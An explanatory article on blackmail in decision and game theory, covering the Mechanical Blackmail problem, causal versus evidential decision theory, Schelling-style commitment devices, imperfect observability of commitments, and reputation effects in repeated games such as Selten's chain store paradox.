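# Refusing blackmail by commitment, and decision theories that refuse without it

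## Blackmail aimed at people who are expected to pay

Blackmail is a demand for money or some other concession, backed by a threat to harm the victim if he refuses. It is a standard example in decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and in game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It interests both fields because the victim's incentives change once he is threatened. Carrying out a threat often hurts the blackmailer too, so a careful blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay and has no reason to threaten someone she knows will refuse. Once a threat has arrived, though, paying usually harms the victim much less than refusing, and the blackmailer can work that out in advance. The literature describes two ways for the victim to deal with this problem. He can make a commitment (or precommitment), a step taken beforehand that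 fixes or constrains his later choice. Or he can follow a theory of rational choice on which refusing is correct even after he has been threatened, and rely on the blackmailer to recognize that he will refuse.

### The Mechanical Blackmail problem

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version of the problem that leaves few details unspecified, which they call the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the agent can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours, and a letter tells him so. She wants the $1,000 but does not want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter. She predicts him perfectly.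 The dollar figures account for everything the two of them care about, including any shame or satisfaction.

They credit the problem to Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). In that version, the victim is a stock-trading AI system, and the blackmailer is a researcher who can predict it because he has obtained its source code. He demands $100 million to deactivate a virus that would otherwise cost each side at least $150 million. The structure is the same, but the demand is much larger relative to the harm, and that difference matters.

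The blackmailer first decides whether to run the program. If she doesn't, nothing further happens. If she does, the agent either pays or refuses. If he pays, he loses $1,000 and she gains $1,000. If he refuses, they each lose $1,000,000.

Game theorists usually solve a game like this by backward induction, which means working out the last move first, then the one before it. The agent moves last. Once the program is running, he loses $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he doesn't, so he pays. The blackmailer can predict this, so she runs the program to get $1,000 instead of nothing.

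The program makes the blackmailer's threat credible, meaning that she would have reason to carry it out, or could not avoid carrying it out, when the time came. In ordinary blackmail, she still has to choose after a refusal whether to do what she threatened. The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* describes extortion this way, with a final branch at which the extorter carries out the threat or drops it, and it stipulates that dropping it is better for the extorter. By backward induction, she would drop the threat, so the victim can safely resist, and she gains nothing by making it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, put this difficulty at the centre of the subject. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so he has to find some way to make it plausible, and one of the techniques Ellsberg lists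 is to bind oneself irrevocably. A program that its author cannot stop does this by removing the last branch of the tree, which leaves the agent with the final move.

### Two equilibria, only one of them credible

Backward induction gives one answer, but the game has another stable outcome. Understanding it requires the idea of a strategy, which is a complete plan for every point at which a player might have to move, including points the game may never reach. The agent has two strategies here: pay if threatened, which makes it a payer, or refuse if threatened, which makes it a refuser.

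| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer runs the program | Agent −$1,000; blackmailer +$1,000 | Agent −$1,000,000; blackmailer −$1,000,000 |
| Blackmailer leaves it alone | Both $0 | Both $0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. "Run the program, pay" is a Nash equilibrium because the agent would lose another $999,000 by switching to refusal, and the blackmailer would give up $1,000 by holding off. "Leave it alone, refuse" is also one, because the blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 by running the program, and the agent would gain nothing by becoming a payer when nobody is asking him for money. In each of the other two cells, at least one player would do better by changing strategy, so neither is an equilibrium.

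Refusal can deter the blackmailer, and the agent much prefers the equilibrium in which it does. But this equilibrium has a fault that *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) describes in general terms. A strategy in a Nash equilibrium may include a bad move at a point that the players reach with probability zero. The agent's plan to give up $1,000,000 to save $1,000 is such a move, and it looks harmless only because the letter never comes.

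Game theorists have a stricter test, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point onwards. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines a subgame perfect equilibrium as a combination of strategies that gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, not only in the game as a whole. In Mechanical Blackmail, the relevant subgame starts once the program is running. Only the agent still has a choice, and his best choice is to pay. "Run the program, pay" is therefore subgame perfect, but "leave it alone, refuse" is not, because the refusal is not credible. If the blackmailer ran the program anyway, the agent would want to pay.

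The victim is in much the same position as Ellsberg's threatener, though it is a little odd to describe him as the one making an empty threat. He announces that he will do something costly to both himself and the blackmailer if she does something he dislikes, and she has every reason to doubt him.

People who disagree about what the agent should do still agree on the value of predicted refusal, a refusal that the blackmailer foresees, so that she normally never makes the threat. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares, tells the same story about Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who has found out. Exposure would hurt them both. Donald is better off paying hush money, and Stormy knows it, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If she knew that he would refuse and expose her, she would not try.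 Schwarz considers this standard lore in decision theory, an example of how a person can be better off irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the advantage but deny that refusing is irrational.

### How accurate the prediction has to be

A perfect predictor never sends the letter to someone who would refuse to pay. This makes refusing seem to have no downside, and makes it hard to ask what a refuser should do after receiving the letter, because that can never happen. Schwarz therefore assumes a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but not infallible, and Yudkowsky and Soares also analyze a case with a small error rate.

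Let *r* be the sum the blackmailer demands and *L* the harm to the victim if the threat takes effect. Let *e* be the chance that she makes a mistaken threat, meaning that she wrongly predicts payment and threatens a refuser. Suppose also that she threatens every payer. A payer then always loses *r*. A refuser usually loses nothing and occasionally loses *L*, so that his average loss is *e* × *L*. Being a refuser is better when

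*e* × *L* < *r*, which is the same as *e* < *r* / *L*.

In Mechanical Blackmail *r* / *L* is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or 0.1%. The blackmailer has to be wrong about refusers less than once in a thousand times. Yudkowsky and Soares choose an error rate of 0.09%, just under the line, at which a refuser loses $900 on average against the payer's $1,000. At 0.11% he would lose $1,100 and paying would be the better policy. (Their paper gives 0.011% as the rate at which it is better to pay. This looks like a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% a refuser loses only $110 on average.)

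The threshold depends heavily on the size of the demand. On Soares and Fallenstein's figures, *r* / *L* is two thirds if the harm is at its minimum of $150 million, and a refuser comes out ahead even if the researcher wrongly threatens him more than half the time. Schwarz imagines a demand of $1 to prevent the victim's ruin. If ruin counts as a loss of $1,000,000, the blackmailer's error rate has to be below one in a million for refusal to come out ahead. A small demand is therefore harder to resist by this route than a large one.

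At an error rate of 0.09%, 9,991 refusers in 10,000 lose nothing and the other nine lose $1,000,000 each. On average, refusers do slightly better than payers, but those nine do far worse than any payer. Much of the argument over whether refusal is rational is about those nine.

The blackmailer gains $1,000 from a payer and loses $1,000,000 on a refuser, so she expects to profit from running the program only if she thinks the chance of payment is above about 99.9%. It is therefore natural for her to choose her targets so carefully. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the researcher stands to gain $100 million or lose $150 million, and confidence of a little over 60% would be enough if he cared only about his average payoff. That may be why they have to add that he is very risk averse.

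If the blackmailer threatens a payer with probability *d*, rather than every time, the payer loses *d* × *r* on average, and refusal is better when *e* / *d* is below *r* / *L*. Refusal helps only if refusers are threatened less often than payers. If the blackmailer cannot tell the two apart, or does not care which she is dealing with, then *e* equals *d*, and refusal deters no threats and only turns a loss of *r* into a loss of *L*.

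In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer considers how the victim will respond before she decides whether to make a threat, so the case has to be distinguished from one where she threatens whatever response she expects. She might, for instance, have committed herself to threatening everyone, in the hope that people who see this will give in. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, another Alignment Forum post, treats blackmail as a case of Chicken. In that game, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face, and a player who is first to commit to going straight beats a rational opponent. A reputation for refusing comes too late to change the mind of a blackmailer who has already committed herself.

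### What the two standard theories advise once the letter has arrived

Philosophers have mostly argued over two theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), he chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Let *V* be the value of the outcome, *a* an act and *x* what the agent has observed. An EDT agent chooses the act that maximizes E(*V* | *x*, *a*), the expected value given the observation and the act. A CDT agent instead maximizes E(*V* | *x*, do(*a*)), where "do" means setting the act by hand and letting only its causal consequences change.

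Once an agent who follows CDT has received the letter, he takes the running program as given, because nothing he does now can have prevented it. He pays because he would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000.

An agent who follows EDT also pays, even though refusing might seem to be good evidence that he is someone blackmailers leave alone, since refusers rarely get letters. He does reason from such evidence in Newcomb's problem, the best-known dispute between EDT and CDT. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave behind the $1,000 in another box. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, because the contents are already settled. An agent who follows EDT leaves the $1,000, because taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there.

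Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT and CDT agree if the boxes are transparent. An agent who can see the million learns nothing more about it from his own choice, so under EDT he compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes, as he would under CDT. The blackmail letter works like the transparent box, because the agent already knows from it that he is being blackmailed, and refusing cannot be evidence that he is not. If he is certain that the predictor is perfect, then given the letter, his refusing has probability zero. EDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it does not consider acts of probability zero, so he still pays.

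Both agents therefore pay, and a blackmailer who knows which theory they follow knows that it is safe to threaten them. The agents can see this too, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares, each would pay, before any threat exists, for the chance to bind itself to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent following CDT would pay a blackmailer but would also build agents that refuse. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as an alternative, is meant to let agents refuse without binding themselves first, because they treat the blackmailer's prediction as something that varies with their own decision.

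Preferring to be a refuser doesn't help the victim unless the blackmailer believes he is one, and she has just watched him conclude that he should pay. How can an agent get others to predict that he will refuse, and what does he lose by doing so?

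## Making payment impossible or too expensive

The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail expects the agent to pay because paying is his best move once the program is running. He can change her prediction by making sure beforehand that paying won't be his best move. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the general method in the 1950s, writing in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself.

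An agent can gain by losing the option to pay, because the blackmailer responds to the options she thinks he has. If she thinks he can't pay, she has a choice between losing $1,000,000 and losing nothing, so she leaves him alone and he keeps the $1,000 she would have demanded. A person who chooses alone never gains by losing an option, since he could simply leave it unused.

Removing the option to pay also makes the equilibrium "leave it alone, refuse" subgame perfect, because the agent can then only refuse if a letter comes.

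Schelling wrote mostly about bargainers and people who make threats, but he noted that someone who expects a threat can use similar techniques. That person can get rid of the means to pay, attach a penalty to paying, hand the decision to somebody else, or be someone who can't bear to pay.

### Removing the means to pay

Schelling collected everyday examples of people who are safer because they can't do what a threatener would want. A time lock on a bank vault means that nobody gains by pointing a gun at the staff. Some trucks carry a notice that the driver does not control the alarm and lock system. Yale did not let instructors change a grade once they had recorded it. A mandatory secret ballot protects voters who fear coercion, though it annoys those who would like to sell their votes. Schelling also suggested a law that would confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives at once, so that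 the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom, though he admitted that this was perhaps impractical.

In Mechanical Blackmail, the agent would have to put $1,000 out of his own reach for 24 hours. If he freezes his bank account, he can still borrow the money from a friend or sell his watch, and with $1,000,000 at stake he will try everything. The blackmailer knows this, so a frozen account alone won't convince her that he can't pay. Small demands are again harder to block than large ones, because few people could quickly raise the $100 million in Soares and Fallenstein's version without the consent of a bank or a board. An agent who does put $1,000 out of reach also can't spend it on anything else.

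The target could also make himself impossible to reach. As Schelling says, a racketeer can't sell protection if he never finds his customer at home. But this works only if the blackmailer knows that her letter won't arrive. If she thinks it will, she runs the program, nobody stops it, and they both lose $1,000,000.

### A penalty for paying

In Schelling's best-known example of a penalty, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this, but the buyer wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. At a price of $16,001, the house would cost him $21,001, more than it is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can take $16,000 or keep the house.

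A victim of blackmail can do the same. Let *F* be a penalty that he will owe if he pays. Paying then costs him *r* + *F* and refusing costs him *L*, so he refuses only if

*r* + *F* > *L*.

With a demand of $1,000 and a harm of $1,000,000, *F* has to be more than $999,000. The table gives the results when the blackmailer predicts perfectly.

| Penalty | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing | His best move if threatened | What happens |
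|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay | She threatens him and he loses $1,000 |
| $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay | She threatens him and he loses $501,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuse | She leaves him alone and he loses nothing |

A penalty of $500,000 is much worse than no penalty. The agent still prefers paying, and the blackmailer foresees this. She blackmails him anyway, because she doesn't care that he must also pay $500,000 to someone else, and he loses $501,000 instead of $1,000. A penalty large enough to make him refuse costs him only the price of arranging it, because he never pays the blackmailer and so never owes the penalty.

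He also has to set the penalty before he knows her demand. If she lowers it to $1, the penalty must exceed $999,999, so a penalty of $1,000,000 is enough for any demand, provided that the harm is no greater than $1,000,000. If she finds a secret whose exposure would cost him $3,000,000, he will pay her $1,000 and the penalty on top. He therefore has to guess the worst harm anyone could threaten, and a low guess leaves him worse off than if he had set no penalty.

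The other difficulty is that the person who would collect the penalty may agree to waive it. In the house example, the third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling points out that the seller can therefore offer him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and he has every reason to take it. Blackmail makes this problem worse because the victim wants to be released too. Once the letter has come, the victim would give almost $999,000 to be free of the penalty, and the contract holder will receive nothing if the victim refuses to pay the blackmailer. The two can agree on a price that leaves them both better off, after which the victim pays the blackmailer $1,000. A blackmailer who expects them to make this deal runs the program.

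Schelling suggests making the bet with so many people that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagines institutions whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A third possibility is a penalty that nobody collects and so nobody can waive. Alexander Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, considers an agent who can lower an outcome's value to him but never raise it. Such an agent might build a robot that hurts him if he gives in to blackmail. He might also promise not to give in. On Pruss's model, a promise makes breaking one's word worse but doesn't make keeping it better. Otherwise people would have a reason to promise things they would do anyway, such as eating breakfast.

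Pruss tries to fix a weakness in a simpler proposal, in which the agent just adopts a policy of refusing. The policy is worth adopting before any threat, but once a threat arrives the agent does better to drop it, and a good predictor knows that he will. Pruss instead considers an agent who can only lower values, so he can add penalties to his options but can't remove them. Suppose he has attached a penalty of $1,000,000 to paying. After the letter arrives, paying would cost him $1,001,000 and refusing $1,000,000. Adding a $2,000 penalty to refusing would lead him to pay, but he has no reason to add it, because it would raise his loss from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000. So he refuses, and a blackmailer who predicts this leaves him alone. Pruss concludes that even a perfectly rational agent could have good reason to set up punishments for himself.

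This works for the robot if the agent can't switch it off, but it is less clear that it works for promises. Heath White, commenting on Pruss's post, mentions the guilt and disapproval that follow a broken commitment. Pruss thinks that breaking a commitment is itself a loss of wellbeing, whatever anybody feels. On either view, breaking the promise would have to be as bad for the agent as losing $999,000, which seems unlikely.

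Promises are also open to interpretation. Schelling describes how a bargainer who wants to concede looks for an interpretation of his commitment that permits it, and how a clever opponent helps him find one. A victim who has promised never to pay blackmail might welcome an invoice for consulting, because he could pay it and claim to have kept his promise.

### A delegate who will not pay

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) uses a small game to show how giving the decision to someone else can help. One player picks left or right, and the other sees this and picks top or bottom. A third person, who so far has no part in the game, would receive the last number in each cell of the payoff table.

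| | First player picks left | First player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | First 3, second 5, third 2 | First 2, second 0, third 1 |
| Bottom | First 4, second 0, third 1 | First 5, second 1, third 0 |

If the second player decides himself, he answers left with top and right with bottom. The first player would get 3 from left and 5 from right, so she picks right, and the second player gets 1. Now suppose he irrevocably hands his move to the third person, who does better with top whichever side the first player picks. The first player would now get only 2 from right, so she picks left, and the second player gets 5. Even if he has to pay the third person's 2 out of that, he keeps 3 instead of 1.

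The victim of blackmail could hand control of his money to a lawyer who will lose a bonus if any of it goes to a blackmailer. A penalty on the victim himself would have to be more than $999,000, because he would weigh it against his own ruin. The lawyer doesn't face ruin, so a bonus of $100 might be enough, at least if he has no sympathy for his client.

But after the letter arrives, the victim would gladly offer the lawyer far more than $100 to make the transfer. The delegate therefore has to be out of the victim's reach as well as indifferent to the victim's fate. Most of Schelling's examples have this feature. A buyer's agent has authority to offer no more than $16,000, and the directors who set the limit can't meet again for several months. A messenger carries an offer so far away that new instructions can't reach him in time. A firm hires an agency to collect its debts partly because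 the debtors then can't plead with the firm. Requiring several signatures on a cheque is a milder version, since the victim would have to persuade everyone who signs.

Schelling adds that it may be rational to choose irrational partners or agents. His examples are thugs who collect extortion money and commanders known to like retaliating, but a potential victim could also choose a trustee known to be stubborn. The blackmailer may then look for something to use against the trustee. Schelling notes that employers who rotate watchmen and policemen, or assign them in random pairs, make them harder to bribe and also protect them from threats.

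### Pride and anger

Some people would refuse to pay without any robot or lawyer, because giving in would be unbearable to them. If paying would humiliate the agent, that humiliation is an internal penalty and counts as part of *F* in the inequality. He doesn't have to pay anyone to impose it, and no third party can release him from it.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger and guilt work as evolved commitment devices. People who are prone to anger will retaliate against a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off, and others can believe the anger because it is hard to fake. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had made a related argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Schelling had noticed the strategic side of this in 1956, when he wrote that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him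 $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener can pretend to want revenge badly enough to hurt himself for it, though Schelling thought this was probably easiest for people who really do want revenge.

Schwarz uses the same idea against functional decision theory. He argues that a designer who wants an agent that refuses blackmail can change what the agent cares about without changing the theory of rational choice. If Donald is so proud that he would rather harm both himself and Stormy than submit, refusing is rational for him under causal decision theory (CDT). Schwarz observes that CDT agents "with a vengeful streak" also rarely face blackmail.

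Pride and vengefulness both favour refusal, but they do it differently. Pride makes paying worse. Vengefulness makes refusing better, because the victim gets some satisfaction, *S*, from seeing the blackmailer exposed. With both in play he refuses when

*r* + *F* > *L* − *S*.

The difference between pride and vengefulness matters if she threatens him by mistake and he refuses. A proud man bears the full $1,000,000 loss, because his pride only makes paying feel worse, while a vengeful man gets some enjoyment from refusing, which offsets part of the loss.

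In Mechanical Blackmail, *F* and *S* together would have to be worth more than $999,000 to protect the agent from a demand for $1,000, and few people are proud enough for that. Feelings of ordinary strength are more likely to be enough when the demand is close in size to the harm, or when exposure would be embarrassing but not ruinous.

Yudkowsky and Soares would also object that this changes the problem. Their dollar figures already include any shame or satisfaction, so an agent with that much pride isn't in Mechanical Blackmail. He loses less by refusing, so he should refuse under every decision theory. Schwarz's proposal offers a way to build an agent that blackmailers avoid, but it leaves open what an agent without such feelings should do when the letter comes.

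The blackmailer also has to recognize the feeling. Schelling thought genuine obstinacy might be the best defence because it is more convincing than an imitation, but he warned that both sides lose if it fails to convince the threatener. A blackmailer who has never met the victim may have little evidence of his obstinacy except his reputation.

### Committing to a small chance of refusal

The agent doesn't have to rule out payment completely. Since the blackmailer needs to be about 99.9% sure of payment before she can expect a profit, a small chance of refusal is enough to deter her. Let *q* be that chance. On average she receives

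(1 − *q*) × $1,000 − *q* × $1,000,000,

which is negative when *q* is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.0999%. Suppose the agent installs a device that draws a number from 1 to 1,000 when a blackmail letter arrives and makes it impossible for him to pay if the number is 1. In 1,000 draws the blackmailer would collect $999,000 and lose $1,000,000. She would lose $1 per threat on average, so if she cares about averages and can see the device, she leaves him alone.

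If the blackmailer threatens the victim anyway, a device that blocks payment one time in a thousand is far less dangerous than a full commitment. The victim pays $1,000 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $1,000,000 in the other, an average loss of $1,999. A victim who has ruled out payment completely loses $1,000,000 every time, so his commitment is worthwhile only if such mistaken threats are very rare. With the one-in-a-thousand device, the victim does better than one who always pays, even if the blackmailer overlooks the device almost half the time.

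A margin of $1 is too thin to rely on. If exposure would cost the blackmailer only $500,000, she would make an average profit of $499 per threat. A 1% chance of refusal would deter anyone who stood to lose more than $99,000, but it would raise the agent's average loss from a mistaken threat to $10,990. To find the smallest chance that would deter the blackmailer, the agent needs to know a good deal about what she stands to lose.

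The scheme fails if the blackmailer can foresee the draw. She then sends the letter only when the device will let him pay, which is 99.9% of the time, and the scheme saves him an average of $1. This is a serious problem when she is a perfect predictor. If the number comes from a program she can read, she can run it herself before deciding, so the draw has to depend on something even she can't predict.

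Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) study this kind of commitment in general in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*. A mixed strategy chooses among acts at random, with a fixed probability for each. They show that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy before the other player responds does at least as well as in the equilibria of the game where both move at once.

Schelling described a similar tool for threateners, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. Even if nobody would believe a country's threat to start a nuclear war, the country can still take steps that create some risk of one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in a tribute reprinted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, credits Schelling with showing that uncertain retaliation is more credible and more efficient than certain retaliation. The agent's device is similarly more efficient than a full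 commitment, because it deters the blackmailer with a much smaller expected loss if something goes wrong. But it isn't automatically more credible. When the device draws a 1, the agent will be as desperate to get round it as he would be with a full commitment, so it has to hold just as firmly.

### What the blackmailer has to see

A commitment protects the agent only if he makes it before the blackmailer makes her prediction, she can see it, and he can't undo it. Schelling says it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives if the other side has already committed itself to the threat. Similarly, an agent who freezes his money once the program is running only ensures that he will lose $1,000,000. The agent can undo a mere policy, or a penalty that a friendly third party can waive, so neither protects him.

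Schelling writes that to communicate a commitment, a person has to communicate evidence that it exists, and some evidence is hard to convey from a distance. You can post a signed cheque, but you can't prove over the telephone that the signature is authentic. A victim's claim to have a robot at home doesn't prove that the robot exists, because any victim who was willing to pay would say the same thing.

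Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that nearly perfect evidence is much less useful than perfect evidence. He found that even a slight error in observing the first player's move eliminates the advantage of moving first.

His argument carries over to blackmail. Suppose a completely effective device costs the agent $100, and the blackmailer gets a signal of whether he has bought it that is wrong once in 10,000 times. If she is sure he has bought it, she treats a signal of "no device" as an error and leaves him alone whatever the signal is. But then he can save $100 by not buying it, so she was wrong to be sure. If she is sure he hasn't bought it, she treats a signal of a device as an error and threatens him regardless. Buying one would then waste $100 and leave him unable to pay, so he doesn't buy it, and she is right. If both follow definite plans, the only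 equilibrium is the one in which he has no protection and she threatens him.

The sign on the truck raises the same problem. If robbers always believed it, the owner could put up the sign without buying the lock.

Bagwell's example is a market with two firms. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) gives it simple payoffs. If the second firm observes the first's output perfectly, the first commits to a large output, the second responds by producing less, and the first earns 2. If the second firm is instead sure that the first's output will be large, and produces less whatever signal it gets, the first can secretly cut its output and earn 3, so this is no longer an equilibrium. The only remaining equilibrium in which neither firm randomizes gives each firm 1.

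Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on restricting players to definite plans, called pure strategies. If the players may randomize, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, and when the error is small, its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation. In the market example with a 1% error, the first firm chooses the large output 99% of the time. The second gives way whenever the signal indicates a large output, and about 49% of the time when it doesn't. The first firm earns about 1.99 on average, almost the full 2.

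Randomizing helps because the second player is no longer sure what the first has done, so she has a reason to heed the signal. In the blackmail case, with the $100 device and an error rate of one in 10,000, the agent buys the device about 91% of the time. The blackmailer leaves him alone if the signal shows a device and threatens him about 11% of the time if it doesn't. Buying the device loses him the $100 price plus about $11 on average from mistaken threats, and going without it also loses him about $111 on average, so he is willing to do either. When the signal shows no device, he is unprotected about 99.9% of the time, which makes the blackmailer indifferent between threatening him and leaving him alone. His average loss of $111 is slightly more than the $100 he would lose if she could see perfectly, and much less than the $1,000 he loses without protection.

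In Mechanical Blackmail with a $100 device, this equilibrium exists only if the signal is wrong less than about 0.09% of the time. At higher error rates, the blackmailer would threaten protected agents by mistake so often that the device wouldn't be worth buying, even if she trusted every signal.

The unprotected equilibrium also remains, and theorists disagree about which one to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one close to full commitment. A more general result by Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, also supports this view. They prove that, except in games with special coincidences in their payoffs, at least one of the outcomes players can reach with perfect observation approximately survives when a little noise is added. Oechssler and Schlag are more doubtful. They study players who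 gradually learn or imitate what works, and find that under most of the processes they examine, players can settle on the outcome without commitment, which is often the only long-run result.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on economics students in Berlin. Each treatment had 20 first movers and 20 second movers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. With a 1% error in the signal, 13 of the first movers chose the committed action in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With a 10% error, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's prediction fit the results poorly, and the fit got worse as the players gained experience. Still, second movers lost only a few marks if they misread a signal, while a blackmailer who misreads one loses a thousand times what she hoped to gain, and so does her victim.

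Checking the evidence may also cost something, and according to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing the first mover can make commitment worthless in many standard games. A blackmailer who is sure that the agent has bought a commitment device won't pay to check, and if she won't check, he has no reason to buy one. The result weakens when the players are less than fully rational. It also depends on what information the second mover can buy. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets her choose how precise a signal to pay for and finds a mixed-strategy equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

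## Reputation for refusal, and what ransom policies show

A victim who expects more than one demand may have a reason to refuse even without a commitment device, because his answer today can change what later blackmailers expect. Refusing costs him *L*. If it persuades everyone who would have threatened him later to leave him alone, he also saves *r* each time. He comes out ahead if the number of demands he avoids paying, counting today's, is greater than

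*L* / *r*.

In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing breaks even at 1,000 demands, counting today's and 999 later ones. Few people can expect to be blackmailed that often. On Soares and Fallenstein's figures, the break-even number is only 1.5, so their trading system gains by refusing if that deters even one later researcher. A victim who doesn't know how many demands to expect can use the chance that each one is the last. If that chance is constant, he gains by refusing only if it is below *r* / *L*, which is 0.1% in Mechanical Blackmail.

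If a victim refuses a blackmailer and she publishes his secret, later blackmailers need different secrets to threaten him with. When there is only one blackmailer with one secret, refusing ends her demands whatever she thinks of him, because she has nothing left to publish. With several blackmailers, refusing the first helps only if the later ones take it as a sign that he will refuse them too, and it isn't obvious that they should.

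### The chain store paradox

Selten, who devised the test of subgame perfection, set out the difficulty in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, and in one town after another a local competitor decides whether to open. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town. If the competitor opens, the chain can share the market and earn 2, or start a price war that leaves both with nothing. Price wars in the early towns look worthwhile because they could deter later competitors. If the chain's readiness to fight keeps 17 competitors out and it shares the market with the last three, it earns 91 in total, compared with 40 for sharing everywhere. Even if ten competitors open and face price wars before the next seven stay out, the chain earns 41.

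Backward induction leads to the chain's total payoff of 40. In the twentieth and last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the competitor opens because she can foresee this. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore not change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain shares the market in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first. Selten accepted the logic, but he thought deterrence was closer to how people actually reason.

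A victim who faces a known number of blackmailers pays them all. When the last one arrives, he has no reputation left to protect, so he pays her as he would pay a one-off blackmailer. The one before her knows that refusing can't help him with the last, so he pays her too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier blackmailer, whether there are 20 or a million. If he did refuse an early demand, the others would have to regard it as a mistake, which would give them no reason to expect another refusal.

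The argument requires a last encounter that everyone can foresee. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, note that deterrence can be an equilibrium that passes Selten's test if the game is repeated forever. Their own solution keeps the last encounter and changes another assumption.

### A small doubt about what kind of victim he is

In Selten's game, everyone knows exactly what the chain gains and loses. Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) in a companion article, suppose instead that the competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys a price war.

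Kreps and Wilson work through a numerical example that can be restated as blackmail. Suppose 20 blackmailers come one after another, each knowing what happened with the earlier ones. Each can demand $100 from the same victim. Exposure would cost the victim $150 and the blackmailer $100. The victim is probably an ordinary man who would rather pay than be exposed, but the blackmailers think there is a 10% chance that he is proud and would rather be exposed than pay. Since each blackmailer stands to gain or lose $100, she threatens him only if she thinks the chance of refusal is below 50%.

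The last blackmailer expects an ordinary man to pay, so she puts the chance of refusal at 10% and threatens him.

With two blackmailers left, the ordinary man can gain by refusing if it makes the last blackmailer think he may be proud. In equilibrium he refuses some of the time. If he always paid at this point, a refusal would prove that he was proud and the last blackmailer would leave him alone, so he would do better to refuse, losing an extra $50 now to save $100 later. If he always refused, the last blackmailer would learn nothing from a refusal, since both kinds of man would refuse, and she would threaten him anyway, so he would lose the extra $50 for nothing. He therefore refuses just often enough that the last blackmailer, after seeing a refusal, thinks he is equally likely to be proud or ordinary. This requires a total chance of refusal of 20%, half from proud men and half from ordinary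 ones.

When more blackmailers are still to come, a reputation for refusing is worth more to the ordinary man, so he imitates the proud one more often. The table gives the chance of refusal if nobody has tested him yet.

| Blackmailers left, including this one | Chance that he refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Threatens him |
| 2 | 20% | Threatens him |
| 3 | 40% | Threatens him |
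| 4 | 80% | Leaves him alone |
| 5 or more | 100% | Leaves him alone |

The first 17 blackmailers leave him alone. The eighteenth threatens him, and there is a 60% chance that he pays. If he pays, the last two know he is ordinary and collect $100 each as well. If he refuses, the nineteenth blackmailer raises her estimate of the chance that he is proud to 25%, which makes her indifferent between threatening him and leaving him alone.

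The first 17 blackmailers stay away because they can work out that the ordinary man would refuse, so he never has to prove it to them. If he paid the first blackmailer, he would save $50 and invite 19 more demands for $100. Unlike in Selten's game, his refusal is credible, because refusing would be in his interest if one of them did threaten him.

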